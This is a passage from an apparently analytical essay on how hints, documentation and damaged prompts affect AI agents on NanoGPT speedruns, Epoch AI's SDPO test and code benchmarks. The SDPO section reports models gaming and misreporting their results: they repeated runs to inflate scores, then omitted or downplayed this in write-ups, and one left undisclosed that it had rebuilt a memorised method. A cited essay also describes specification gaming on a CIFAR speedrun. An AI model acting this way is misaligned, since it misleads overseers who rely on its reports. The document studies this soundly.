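If the old record is 300 seconds, the new one is 240 and the agent's script takes 270, the agent has saved 30 of the 60 seconds and its FSR is 0.5. A script that takes 240 seconds scores 1, an unchanged script scores 0 and one slower than the old record scores below 0. Unlike pass@1, the measure gives partial credit, but it is sensitive to noise when two records are close together. If they are 10 seconds apart, an unchanged script that happens to run 2 seconds faster scores 0.2. Gaps of that size are likely late in the race, when a full run took about three minutes.

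Zhao and colleagues tested R1, OpenAI's o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each of five scaffolds gave the model a summary of every run and allowed up to 20 versions of the script, each running for at most an hour. The scaffolds differed in how they chose what to work on next:

| Scaffold | How it searches |
|---|---|
| Flat | Writes every version afresh from the old record and keeps the best |
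| Tree | Makes one first version, then repeatedly writes three variants of the fastest script so far |
| Forest | As tree, but with three first versions |
| AIDE | Makes three first versions, then either improves the fastest script or repairs one that crashed, one new version at a time |
| Multi-AIDE | As AIDE, but with three new versions at a time |

With 19 tasks, six hint conditions, five scaffolds, four models and three repeats, the experiment comprised 6,840 runs.

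### How much each hint helped

Without hints, no combination of model and scaffold recovered more than 0.20 of the human speedup on average. The table gives the average FSR with hints, first for flat search and then for multi-AIDE.

| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 0.40 / 0.43 | 0.13 / 0.16 | 0.18 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.18 |
| Prose | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.10 / 0.14 |
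| Mini-paper | 0.17 / 0.25 | 0.13 / 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.06 / 0.19 |
| Pseudocode and prose | 0.27 / 0.37 | 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.18 / 0.19 | 0.14 / 0.09 |
| All three | 0.24 / 0.46 | 0.30 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.26 | 0.21 / 0.20 |

Pseudocode at least doubled o3-mini's score, bringing it to between 0.40 and 0.43 with all five scaffolds. This suggests that o3-mini did poorly without hints partly because it did not know the idea. But even with the pseudocode, it recovered less than half of the speedup. Either it could not carry out the rest, or the pseudocode left out something that mattered. The second explanation is plausible because R1 was instructed to avoid implementation details when drafting the pseudocode, and those details can account for much of the gain in a race measured in seconds.

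One of Zi and colleagues' models solved nearly all of the parallel programming tasks when given written steps. But each of those tasks requires one short, correct function, while the speedrun requires changing a full training script so that it runs faster than code skilled people have already tuned.

Adding more text to the prompt did not reliably help. With flat search, adding prose to the pseudocode lowered o3-mini's score from 0.40 to 0.27, and adding the mini-paper as well left it at 0.24. The prose and mini-paper described the same change as the pseudocode, so o3-mini did worse even with the useful hint still in its prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that o3-mini may be less able to use long prompts. The multi-AIDE results are evidence against a simple version of that explanation, because o3-mini scored highest there with all three hints, at 0.46. Its lead over pseudocode alone, at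 0.43, is no bigger than the variation between repeated runs, but the long prompt did not hurt with that scaffold. The extra text may make the first attempt worse, and a scaffold with repairs and several branches may let the model recover.

R1, by contrast, generally did worse with a single hint than with none, although it had drafted the hints itself. Zhao and colleagues think that R1 tried to make the complicated changes and produced faulty code. Without a hint, it often left the script almost unchanged, which was safe but scored about zero. With all three hints, it scored between 0.24 and 0.41, depending on the scaffold, well above its results with any single hint.

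The prompts also differed in their planning instructions. The no-hint prompt included instructions to analyse the task, consider several ideas, write pseudocode for each step and then carry out the plan, whereas the prompt with a hint requested only code. Some of the apparent harm from a single hint could therefore come from losing the planning step. Comparisons between hints are safer because all of those runs used the same prompt around the hint.

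For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the mini-paper was the best single hint with four of the five scaffolds. With AIDE, Claude scored 0.34 when given the mini-paper and 0.14 when given pseudocode. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same whatever it received. So no one format was best for every model, and a researcher who had tested only o3-mini would have concluded that pseudocode was the best format.

The choice of hint also changed how the models compared. With flat search and pseudocode, o3-mini scored three times as high as R1, a difference too large to be noise. With flat search and all three hints, R1 scored 0.30 and o3-mini 0.24, a difference small enough to be noise. The claim that o3-mini is better than R1 at implementing research ideas is therefore true when the models are given pseudocode, but unsupported when they are given all three hints.

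An average can also misrepresent a typical run. When Zhao and colleagues averaged only the middle half of the scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored close to zero, so a minority of good runs must have produced most of their averages. Claude's scripts crashed more often than the other models' but sometimes ran much faster than the old record. Gemini's scripts crashed less often but seldom achieved the speedup that the hint described.

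An agent could make a script faster without following the hint, so Zhao and colleagues measured how similar each script was to the next human record. They used a numerical measure of code similarity and R1's estimate of the share of the human changes that the agent had reproduced. On both measures, agents whose scripts were closer to the human one tended to recover more of the speedup. The link was modest on the first measure, so similarity explains only some of the differences in speed.

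### Help that comes with the task

Besides the hints, the agents also had the previous record's script, written by skilled people, as a starting point in every task. In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave o3-mini all three hints and the multi-AIDE scaffold, but after the first task it had to continue from its own script instead of the previous record's.

o3-mini recovered about 60% of the speedup on the first step, about 20% on the second, and nothing on the third. When it could start the second step from the human script, it recovered about 60%. The hints had not changed, so the loss came from the quality of the code it had to build on. A benchmark that supplies a clean starting point at every step measures single changes, so its average would overstate how far such an agent could get through a long project with the same instructions.

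For one record, Zhao and colleagues tested a different kind of information. The record's speedup comes from FlexAttention, a PyTorch module released in August 2024, possibly after the training of o3-mini and R1 had ended. The models did badly on this task, and an obvious possible cause was that their training data did not cover the module. The researchers added text from the blog post that introduces FlexAttention, with examples of its use.

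| Model | FSR without the documentation | FSR with it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| o3-mini | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Both scores fell. R1's drop is too small to mean much, but the documentation did not help either model. General documentation explains everything a module can do, so the programmer still has to work out which part applies to the script. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that relevant code helped GPT-4 but extra code did not. However, this is only one task, and both models scored close to zero on it from the start, so the result can't show that documentation is useless for a model that is nearer to a solution.

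Some benchmarks penalize such help. In *InnovatorBench* (Wu et al.), agents work on research tasks drawn from published papers and can ask for a hint, which may lower their score. This gives an agent a reason to look for the idea itself first, and it keeps a solution found with help from counting the same as one found without. However, the designers chose the penalty, and nobody knows how many points an agent should lose for being given an idea. The models in the study, which included GPT-5, did better on tasks that mostly required code than on tasks that depended on a delicate algorithm.

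### Newer models on the speedruns

All four models in Zhao and colleagues' study are old by late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The company Prime Intellect has since run 18 newer models on a related contest about the optimizer, the part of the script that updates the model's parameters. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports what share of the gap between a baseline and the human record each model closed, which is the same calculation as FSR. The baseline is 3,290 and the human record is 2,600, where lower is better. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 564 of the 690 points, or 82%.

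| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by its best run | Length of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3, in Prime Intellect's scaffold | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Kimi K3, in its maker's scaffold | 22% | 46% | 5.1 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 achieved half of its result after the first day, so part of its lead over GPT-5.5 comes from running eight times as long, but it was already far ahead at 24 hours. Agents without hints scored at most 0.20 in 2025, so the newer results suggest fast progress. The comparison is inexact because Zhao and colleagues allowed at most 20 hours and asked for one step of the race at a time, while Prime Intellect's agents had days and were measured against the whole distance to the human record.

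A high score on a speedrun is also weaker evidence of a new idea than it looks, because a model can gain a good deal by adjusting settings. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, another essay on LessWrong, describes a similar race to train an image classifier. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both improved on their starting script, but mostly by shortening the training. The original schedule went through the images 10.5 times, and both models cut that to between 9 and 9.75 in every run. Fable made more substantial changes, including to how the network condenses the image and how the software schedules work on the chip. All three models made the training faster, and you can only tell which of them contributed an idea by reading the code.

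A model may also succeed by recalling a solution from its training data. The NanoGPT records are public, and Zhao and colleagues warned that models might have seen them in training. A model that produces Muon without a hint may therefore have reinvented it or recalled it. To test whether a model can find an idea, researchers need an idea that was published after the model's training ended.

### Inventing a method that the model has never seen

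Epoch AI designed its test around that requirement. The group chose a recent technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had finished training before the SDPO paper appeared. Each model received a strong existing method as a baseline, 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips and no internet access. The prompt asked for a new training technique that would beat the baseline and contained no hints about SDPO. The models had to come up with ideas, build them, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

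On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains from outside the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score, despite noting in their own records that this would inflate the result. Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. A false claim of success doesn't affect a score that comes from a hidden test suite. In open research, however, the agent also produces the evidence for its score, so someone has to check that evidence before relying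 on the score.

Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap in the optimizer speedrun but found nothing useful in the SDPO test. The speedrun has a single number to improve and a long public record of what has worked before, while the SDPO test had no such quick feedback and no published answer for the model to remember. It is unclear which difference matters more, and because the test has covered only one technique so far, the result could also reflect something particular to SDPO.

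Epoch AI then tested how models performed when they had details of the method. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out during the study, and both showed signs of having memorised details of the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO, though its write-up did not mention this. In a separate run, Fable 5 received the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original result. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out ideas, as well as generating them, remains a bottleneck.

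That agrees with the speedrun results from 2025, though the two kinds of help were quite different. Zhao and colleagues' hints described a specific change to a specific script. A research paper also covers motivation, related work and experiments on other systems, so readers must pick out what applies to their own code. Fable 5 might have done better with a page of pseudocode for SDPO, but Epoch AI's comparison can't show whether it would have.

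Fable 5.1's attempt shows why finding a good idea and implementing it are hard to separate even in a well-designed test. It began to implement SDPO, which was the right idea, but got several negative results, most likely because something in the implementation or the settings was off. It then switched to another method that contributed little. An agent that has no paper to refer to must judge every idea by such experiments, so weak implementation can make it discard good ideas, and the final score doesn't show whether it discarded them or never had them.

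*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) presents two case studies in which agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents completed all of the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers whom Owen interviewed in 2024 were right that engineering would come first, if engineering means building experiments that run. Making an unfamiliar method perform as well as it did for its inventors has turned out to be harder, and describing the method in the prompt has not been enough to achieve it.

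## Experiments that remove or blur detail

Removing detail from a prompt avoids the risk of giving away part of the solution. Researchers take a benchmark prompt, remove or blur detail in one defined way, keep the hidden tests unchanged and compare the model's scores on the two versions.

The tests still check for the original program, so failures can have different causes. If someone deletes the sentence about odd numbers from the full description of the sorting task but keeps the worked examples, a careful model can still work out the goal. If the examples are deleted too, it has to guess. If someone changes "ascending" to "descending", a model that follows the new prompt perfectly will fail. You can't tell from the size of the drop in score which of these happened, so you also have to read the damaged prompts closely.

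### Ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory descriptions

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, had GPT-4 write ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory versions of the descriptions in HumanEval and MBPP. An ambiguous description has more than one reading, an incomplete one leaves out something the programmer needs, and a contradictory one makes conflicting demands. Five researchers reviewed all the rewritten descriptions, rating 85% as natural and finding the intended fault in 93%. The team then corrected the rest by hand until the reviewers accepted them all.

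The team tested GPT-4 and two sizes each of CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5. The table shows the average pass@1 score across all seven models.

| Description | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7% | 42.1% |
| Incomplete | 45.5% | 24.3% |
| Ambiguous | 40.4% | 25.6% |
| Contradictory | 6.6% | 17.0% |

Larbi and colleagues summarize the losses as 20 to 40 points, but the larger Qwen model lost 77.5 points on HumanEval when given contradictory descriptions. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones on the damaged HumanEval prompts but lost about as many points.

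Scores near zero on the contradictory prompts don't show that a model is weak, because a model that follows these prompts has to fail the tests. One original task asks for the length of a string. Its contradictory version asks for the length "in string format", so a function written to that prompt returns the text "3" where the tests expect the number 3. Another contradictory prompt asks for the n smallest items in a dataset and then for only one item.

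Some of the incomplete prompts have the same flaw. A task to check whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit became "Write a function to check if two numbers differ," which is a complete request for a different and much easier program.

One of the ambiguous prompts asks the model to transform text so that letters that "normally stand tall now crouch", which few developers would write when they meant swapping capitals and small letters. Several published examples also lack the function's name and the sample inputs and outputs that the original prompt included. Unless the team's software supplied the name in some other way, a program with a different function name would fail even if it computed the right result.

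The crashes support the same conclusion. Of the 3,114 errors the team classified, 2,573 were type errors, which Python raises when a function receives the wrong number of arguments or the wrong kind of value. About a fifth of these came from code written from the original descriptions. The rest are consistent with code that was written for roughly the right task but expected different arguments from the ones the tests passed.

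Larbi and colleagues also asked the models to tell 300 clear descriptions from 300 damaged ones. No model scored above 0.47 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect sorting scores 1, so the models could not reliably spot damaged descriptions before writing code.

Milder changes to a prompt lower scores less. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) blurred 1,304 tasks from HumanEval+ (HumanEval with more tests) and BigCodeBench in four ways. They introduced a word, a phrase or a sentence structure that had two meanings, or they left out a detail. The original meaning had to remain a plausible reading, and people checked this for a quarter of the tasks. Across six models, pass@1 fell by an average of 7.2 points.

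Without GPT-4's results on BigCodeBench, even that average loss falls to 4.4 points. GPT-4 lost between 27 and 32 points on that benchmark whichever kind of ambiguity the prompt contained, while no other model lost more than about 10. Such a uniform loss looks more like a problem with the format of GPT-4's answers than four separate misunderstandings.

The checks also missed some cases where blurring the prompt changed the task. One original prompt asks for the product of a number's odd digits, but its blurred version asks for "the product of the digits". For 3526, the tests still require 3 × 5 = 15, but the obvious reading of the blurred prompt gives 180.

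### One constraint, vaguer words or typing errors

Akli, Cordy and colleagues, from the same research group as Larbi, used narrower edits and added a benchmark with longer prompts. They applied three kinds of edit to all 164 HumanEval tasks and 1,055 LiveCodeBench tasks, producing 3,651 damaged prompts. The examples in the table come from a HumanEval task that asks for a function, intersperse, that puts a number between every two neighbours in a list. The last two columns give the average change in pass@1, in percentage points.

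| Edit | Example | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one constraint | "between every two consecutive elements of" becomes "into" | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Use vaguer words and names | intersperse(numbers, delimeter) becomes place_between(items, filler) | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Add formatting noise | "delimeter" becomes "delimter"; a colon disappears | about −1 | −0.4 |

Akli and colleagues tested two sizes each of CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, plus Codestral-22B, StarCoder2-15B, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Each of the ten models gave one answer per prompt, always choosing the most likely token. The paper reports a loss of 1.5 points from formatting noise on HumanEval, but the average loss calculated from the ten models' scores is about 1 point.

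GPT-5-mini made the edits, and a Qwen model classified each one as following the rules or not. Three researchers reviewed a sample of 100 and agreed with 97% of those classifications. The LiveCodeBench prompts with a constraint removed scored lowest, with the Qwen model rating 85% of them as following the rules and only 61% as something a developer might write.

Removing a constraint from the prompt lowers scores on HumanEval. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.3% to 86.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 95.7% to 86.0%, so both lost 9.7 points despite high starting scores. GPT-5-mini failed 17 tasks that it had solved with the original prompt and solved only one that it had previously failed. For Claude, these counts were 19 and three. Counts this uneven would very rarely occur by chance.

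The smaller differences are less reliable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that when two models each give one answer per task, their HumanEval scores must differ by about 8 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Averaging many answers per task lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. The threshold is likely lower still when comparing one model's answers to two versions of a prompt, because those answers probably agree more than two models' answers do. Still, a change of one to four points after formatting noise is weak evidence that the noise affected any single model.

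### Why contest problems lose less

Akli and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to redundancy, meaning that a prompt contains the same information in several places. HumanEval prompts average only 231 characters, which leaves little room for repetition. If someone deletes a condition from a contest problem's list of constraints, the model may still recover it from the prose or a sample.

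They support this by measuring attention, the weights a model gives to earlier parts of the text when it computes the next token. On HumanEval, between 60% and 86% of the attention fell on the description. On LiveCodeBench, between 30% and 50% fell on the input and output rules and the samples. This fits their account, but a part of the prompt can receive a lot of attention without determining the answer.

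Although the average change was only −0.9 points, removing a constraint broke about 20% of the HumanEval answers that had passed with the original prompt, and about 15% of those on LiveCodeBench. The net loss on LiveCodeBench is small because models already failed most of its tasks, so many failures could turn into passes. However, formatting noise alone, such as typing errors, broke about 13% of the passing LiveCodeBench answers. Deleting a constraint therefore did little more harm there than adding noise, which is better evidence for redundancy than the net score.

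But the deleted text may have mattered less. On HumanEval, "between every two consecutive elements" describes most of the task. In a contest problem, the deleted constraint is often a numerical limit, such as the maximum size of a list, which affects how fast the program must run but not what it should compute. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could delete a repeated fact from a contest prompt one copy at a time until none remain. If redundancy explains the result, the score should fall sharply only when the last copy is deleted.

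Even with LiveCodeBench's richer prompts, GPT-5-mini lost 4.0 points when a constraint was missing, with 105 new failures and 65 new passes. (The paper's breakdown labels this row GPT-4o-mini, but the numbers match GPT-5-mini.) That imbalance is hard to explain by chance. The score may have dropped because a model strong enough to choose between a simple method and a fast one needs the stated limits to choose well.

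### When less detail gave better code

Damaging the prompts also turned hundreds of failures into passes on LiveCodeBench. Akli and colleagues argue that details in the original prompts had misled the models.

Their main example is about a network of cities and roads in which exactly one route connects any two cities. The task is to find the shortest trip that visits every city, starting and ending anywhere. A round trip would use every road twice. Because the traveller doesn't have to return, the trip can use the roads along one path only once, and the saving is greatest if that path is the longest in the network:

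shortest trip = 2 × total length of the roads − longest path

The prompt limited each road's length to between 1 and 10^9 and included the note "Beware overflow" beside a sample, since large sums don't fit some number formats. Claude Sonnet 4 subtracted the longest single road instead of the longest path. In the sample, the roads add up to 9, the longest road is 4 and the longest path is 7, so Claude's program returned 2 × 9 − 4 = 14 instead of the correct 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. When the team deleted the limit on road lengths, Claude used the correct formula.

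Akli and colleagues suggest that the limit and the overflow note together drew the model's attention to the largest single value. The wrong formula fails even for star-shaped networks, where every road leads out from one central city, although they describe it as a shortcut that works there. Suppose roads of length 2, 3 and 4 lead out from the centre, which fits all the numbers in the sample. A traveller who starts at the far end of the longest road, makes a detour along the shortest and finishes at the end of the third covers 4 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 11. The wrong formula gives 14, the length of the shortest trip that starts in the centre.

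The model may therefore have made a mistake about the starting point, which is unrelated to the limit on road lengths. The edit also removed only the limit, so the overflow warning would have stayed in the prompt. The example shows that a small deletion changed the program, but the explanation for the change is a guess.

In another example, vaguer wording helped. In the problem, a traveller can exchange each country's currency for that of the next country in a chain, and must end up with as much of the last currency as possible. One model's program worked through the countries from last to first, so money exchanged into one currency was never exchanged into the next. When "currency" and "countries" were replaced with "resource" and "entities", the model wrote a program that worked from first to last and passed. Akli and colleagues believe that the financial vocabulary had suggested working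 backwards.

For each type of edit, they read one model's gains and assigned a cause to each gain. They used Claude Sonnet 4's 54 gains for removed constraints and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's 52 gains for vaguer words.

| Edit | Suggested cause of the gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint removed | The constraint had led the model to read the input in the wrong format | 39% |
| | It had suggested the wrong algorithm | 35% |
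| | It had pushed the model towards a faster but faulty program | 17% |
| | No clear link | 7% |
| | Its vocabulary had matched a memorised wrong solution | 2% |
| Vaguer words | New variable names stopped the model from recalling a wrong solution | 27% |
| | General terms suggested a standard algorithm | 27% |
| | A new function name led to a fresh approach | 13% |
| | Looser wording left the model free to choose a simpler method | 10% |
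| | A reworded input description fixed how the program read its input | 10% |
| | A reworded constraint was clearer | 8% |
| | Other or unclear | 6% |

In the largest group, the algorithm was already correct and the program only misread its input. If a reworded constraint was clearer than the original, the prompt became more specific in that respect, so those cases don't show that less detail helps.

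### Whether the gains are more than chance

Akli and colleagues report 0.99 gains for every loss when LiveCodeBench prompts are reworded in vaguer terms. They interpret this as two opposing effects that cancel out, but a rewording that didn't change the difficulty would produce the same ratio.

Suppose a model would solve a certain task with a share p of all equally clear wordings. If we pick two of these wordings at random, the chance that the model fails with the first and passes with the second is p × (1 − p), and the chance of the reverse is the same. Over 100 tasks with p = 0.5, we would expect 25 gains and 25 losses even though neither wording is better. Always picking the most likely token makes the output repeatable for one exact prompt, but a different wording can still lead to a different program. *Code Roulette* (2025) reports that typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases are enough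 to change the code that models write.

The formatting edit is a useful control because it adds typing errors but is meant to keep every fact. Akli and colleagues don't list its gains and losses separately, so the last row of this table was calculated by subtracting the figures for the other two edits from their totals. That row agrees with the average drop of 0.4 points they report.

| Edit on LiveCodeBench, all ten models | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures |
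|---|---|---|
| Constraint removed | 294 | 387 |
| Vaguer words | 411 | 429 |
| Formatting noise | 296 | 338 |

Typing errors produced 296 gains and removing a constraint produced 294. Typing errors don't free a model from misleading details, so the gains from removing a constraint don't need that explanation either. The two edits do differ in their losses, which suggest that removing a constraint does slight harm on balance. The paper's ratio of 0.89 gains per loss for removing a constraint is an average of the ten models' ratios, raised by StarCoder2's ratio of 2.00. Dividing total gains by total losses gives 0.76, which is further from neutral.

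Vaguer words produced more gains than typing errors did, but also more losses. We would expect this from an edit that changes more of the text.

Akli and colleagues' best argument that the improvements weren't due to chance is that some tasks improved for several models at once. They count 47 tasks, 33 with vaguer words and 14 with a constraint removed, in which at least two models went from failing to passing and none went from passing to failing. But they selected these tasks after seeing the results, and with ten models and over a thousand tasks, some coincidences are certain. If each model's gains and losses had fallen on tasks at random, roughly 65 tasks would have met the same condition. Real gains and losses probably cluster on tasks of medium difficulty, so this estimate is only rough, but it gives no reason to think 47 is unusually many.

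The causes have a similar weakness, because the reviewers knew which program had passed, and someone who knows the outcome can usually find a word in the prompt that seems to explain it. Nobody applied the same list of causes to the losses or to the gains from typing errors. If reviewers found misleading cues just as often in those cases, the shares in the table would mean very little. Akli and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and call for controlled experiments to confirm the causes.

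A proper control would need these steps:

1. Write several neutral rewordings of each prompt that keep every fact and change about as much text as the damaging edit does.
2. Collect many answers to each version, so that each has a success rate instead of a single pass or fail.
3. Pick out the tasks that seem to improve using half of the models, and check them on the other half.
4. Put the suspected cue back on its own, or add it to similar problems, and see whether the same mistake returns.

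Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, included something close to the first step. They changed one piece of logic in each task and updated the prompt, solution and tests to match. As a control, they had the same language model reword the original prompts without changing the task. With rewording, the tested models' scores did not fall on MBPP+ and fell by 5.4% of the original score on BigCodeBench. On the changed tasks, they fell by 11.8% and 45.9%, respectively. Wording therefore explains little of the loss. But these are net scores, so they don't show how many individual answers the rewording changed.

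In the Luxembourg group's next study, *From Failing to Passing*, Akli, Akli and colleagues (2026) used software to search for helpful rewriting rules that restate a problem without adding facts, for example by putting mathematical symbols into plain English. When a model wrote a wrong program from the original prompt, another model applied the rules to the prompt and the first model tried again. This fixed 11.9% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's failures on LiveCodeBench, 21.6% of Codestral's and 36.1% of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

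The study had no neutral rewording for comparison, and it retried only failures, so the score could not go down. Vaguer words had fixed only about 6% of the Qwen and Codestral failures in the earlier experiment, which suggests that the rules do more than change the answers at random. The comparison is rough, since Codestral solved 37% of the tasks with the original prompts in this study and 23% in the earlier one. Most of the rules make a prompt more explicit, so their success would support clear wording rather than the removal of detail.

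### Memorised tasks and renamed functions

Akli and colleagues cite an estimate that between 8% and 18% of HumanEval overlaps with training datasets. Memorisation can make the measured loss from an edit either too small or misleading. If an edit removes a constraint but leaves the function's name and examples, a model that recognises the task can fill the gap from memory, which makes the loss too small. But a model may no longer recognise the task after an edit that changes the name and wording, and the resulting loss can be mistaken for difficulty with vague language. Larbi and colleagues acknowledge that this loss of recognition may explain part of the drops they measured.

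Akli and colleagues tested the effect of function names by rewording the HumanEval descriptions, once with the original names and once with new ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.7% on the original prompts, 96.3% with reworded descriptions, and 89.0% when the functions were also renamed. Across the ten models, rewording the descriptions lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and renaming the functions lowered them by another 3.2. But the effect of renaming varied a lot. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score did not fall, and CodeLlama-34B's rose by 3.6 points.

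Akli and colleagues take the losses as a sign that models use function names to retrieve memorised code. But a name can also matter because it describes the task, and `intersperse` does so more exactly than `place_between`. In Murr and colleagues' experiment, hiding the name hurt performance when the prompt had no description. Memory is an unlikely explanation for that result because the problems were newly written.

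*ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) shows that a renaming test can exaggerate the evidence for memorisation. The team took 111 tasks in TLA+, a language for describing how a system may behave, and replaced the names in them with random strings. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 28% to 18%, mostly because the scoring software required exact names that most of the prompts never stated. A model could guess a conventional name such as TypeOK, but not the random string that replaced it. When the team scored the answers by behaviour and ignored names, the drop shrank to about 3 points.

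They also trained two copies of a Qwen model, each on a different half of the tasks, so they knew which tasks each copy had seen during this training. Renaming still lowered the score by 4.9 points on the tasks a copy had not seen, and by 1.3 points when they repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 4. Unfamiliar names can therefore make a task harder even when the model has no solution to recall. Akli and colleagues' new names were ordinary words, which probably do less harm than random strings, but the 3.2-point drop is small enough that this effect could explain much of it.

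Memorisation may affect results on the contest problems too, because Akli and colleagues gave all ten models the same 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, the full April 2025 release, regardless of when each model's training ended. In *ELABORATION* (2025), a separate benchmark of contest problems, GPT-4o solved 50.6% of the problems that it could have seen in training and 38.7% of those that it could not. The newer problems may also have been harder, which could explain part of the gap. But a model that remembers a problem can fill in a constraint deleted from the prompt, so part of the resilience that Akli and colleagues credit to redundant prompts may come from memory.

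## What models write when the prompt leaves a choice open

A failed test shows that a program is wrong, but not how the model read the prompt. Researchers can investigate that by sending the same prompt many times and comparing what the programs do. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that when a prompt is vague, a model often writes programs that all behave alike and are all wrong. They were testing an assumption behind some tools for detecting vague prompts, which is that a model's answers will differ in the way programmers' answers would. If you asked ten programmers to "sort the even numbers in this list", you would expect several different programs, and the differences would show that the request was unclear.

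### Grouping programs by what they do

Two programs can do the same job with almost no code in common, so the software runs every program on the same inputs and groups those whose outputs match on every input. Each group represents one interpretation of the prompt.

One MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a heterogeneous list, meaning one that mixes numbers with text. For [3, 'pear', 7.5, 4], a program that compares all the numbers returns 7.5, one that compares only whole numbers returns 4, and one that looks for the last word in alphabetical order returns 'pear', so the software puts them in three groups. But it can miss a difference between programs if the inputs it tries don't reveal it. For [3, 'pear', 4], the first two programs both return 4, so the software would group them together if it tried only that list.

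In repeated trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always wrote programs that look for the largest number of any kind, but the benchmark's tests require the largest whole number. Nothing in the prompt favours the whole-number reading, and because the programs all agreed, comparing them would not have revealed that the prompt could be read another way.

Richter and Papadakis use the term "detrimental semantic collapse" for cases where all the programs behave alike and none passes the tests. To a user without tests, this looks the same as agreement on the right program.

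### How often the programs agreed

The experiment covered three models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. Each model wrote up to 25 programs per prompt at a temperature of 0.8. The prompts came from 378 MBPP+ tasks, the 164 HumanEval+ tasks and 182 LiveCodeBench problems published in 2025, in their original form and in the damaged versions that Larbi's and Akli's teams made. For the main results, the software grouped programs by their outputs on the benchmarks' own test inputs.

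Damaged prompts produced more varied programs on average. For Sonnet 4.5, the chance that two random programs would behave differently on a random test input rose by a factor of 2.79. Scores also fell sharply. On MBPP+ with requirements omitted, Sonnet 4.5's pass@1 was 39.1%, 40.6 points below its score with the original prompts. With 25 attempts, it solved 47.6% of these tasks at least once, so the 24 extra attempts gained 8.5 points, about a fifth of the drop caused by omitting the requirements.

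For many tasks, the extra attempts produced no new behaviour. The table shows the share of damaged tasks for which all ten programs behaved alike.

| Damaged prompts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, ambiguous | 59.8% | 50.3% | 73.0% |
| MBPP+, incomplete | 66.1% | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| MBPP+, contradictory | 64.6% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| HumanEval+ | 86.6% | 76.2% | 89.6% |
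| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 53.3% | 44.5% |

The high figures for HumanEval+ are mostly harmless because its damaged prompts still contain examples, which usually show what program is intended. Sonnet 4.5 solved 92.8% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. The results are worse for MBPP+, where the ten programs agreed on a wrong behaviour in 23% to 55% of the damaged tasks, depending on the model and the kind of damage, compared with about 10% of the original tasks.

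Some of Larbi and colleagues' incomplete and contradictory prompts no longer describe the program that the tests check, so part of that increase is not a failure to notice ambiguity. With such a prompt, ten programs that fail the tests in the same way may all be correct answers to the changed prompt. GPT-4.1-mini's rate of agreement on a wrong behaviour was 49.7% with contradictory prompts, 32.3% with incomplete prompts and 23.0% with ambiguous ones. The rate for ambiguous prompts is the best guide to what happens when a prompt has several plausible readings, and it is still about twice the model's 11.1% rate with the original prompts.

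Users comparing programs in practice don't have the benchmark's test inputs, so Richter and Papadakis repeated the grouping for Sonnet 4.5 with 1,000 inputs per task generated with a language model's help. Agreement on a wrong behaviour rose by a factor of 1.03 to 1.14 on MBPP+ and HumanEval+, because these inputs revealed fewer differences between wrong programs. On LiveCodeBench it fell by about half.

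### How many samples would reveal a second reading

Ten matching programs don't prove that the eleventh will match as well. Suppose the model writes a program with some other behaviour with probability ε each time. If the samples are independent, the chance that k of them all miss it is (1 − ε)^k. To keep that chance at or below δ, we need

(1 − ε)^k ≤ δ, and therefore k ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε).

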